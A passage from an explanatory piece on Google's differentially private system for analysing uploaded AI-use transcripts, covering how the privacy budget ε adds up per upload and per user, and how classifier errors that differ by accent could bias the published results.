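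The guarantee covers each upload separately, rather than everything a person uploads. If a phone uploaded a transcript every week for a year at ε = 1, its total ε could reach 52. But Google's announcement, *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, calls the guarantee user-level, and slides for a 2026 talk at a USENIX conference give a "user-level ε=1" for discovering labels. Both descriptions are right if each person uploads only once in the period the figure covers. Cheu and colleagues plan to let the protected program group uploads by person and week, using an identifier that only it can read. Their paper doesn't give the ε used for the Recorder chart.

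Outsiders can check the noise in this system but not the prompt, because Google loads the prompt and the model's weights while the system runs, and neither is part of the policy in the public log. This doesn't weaken anyone's privacy, but it matters if someone wants to use the results as evidence about an AI model. Suppose Gemma wrongly marks 1% of good transcripts as failures for one accent and 1.5% for another. The results would then show a gap of about half a percentage point between two groups that the speech recognition serves equally well, and neither a larger sample nor a larger ε would correct it. An auditor would have to test the classifier on examples with known answers from both groups.
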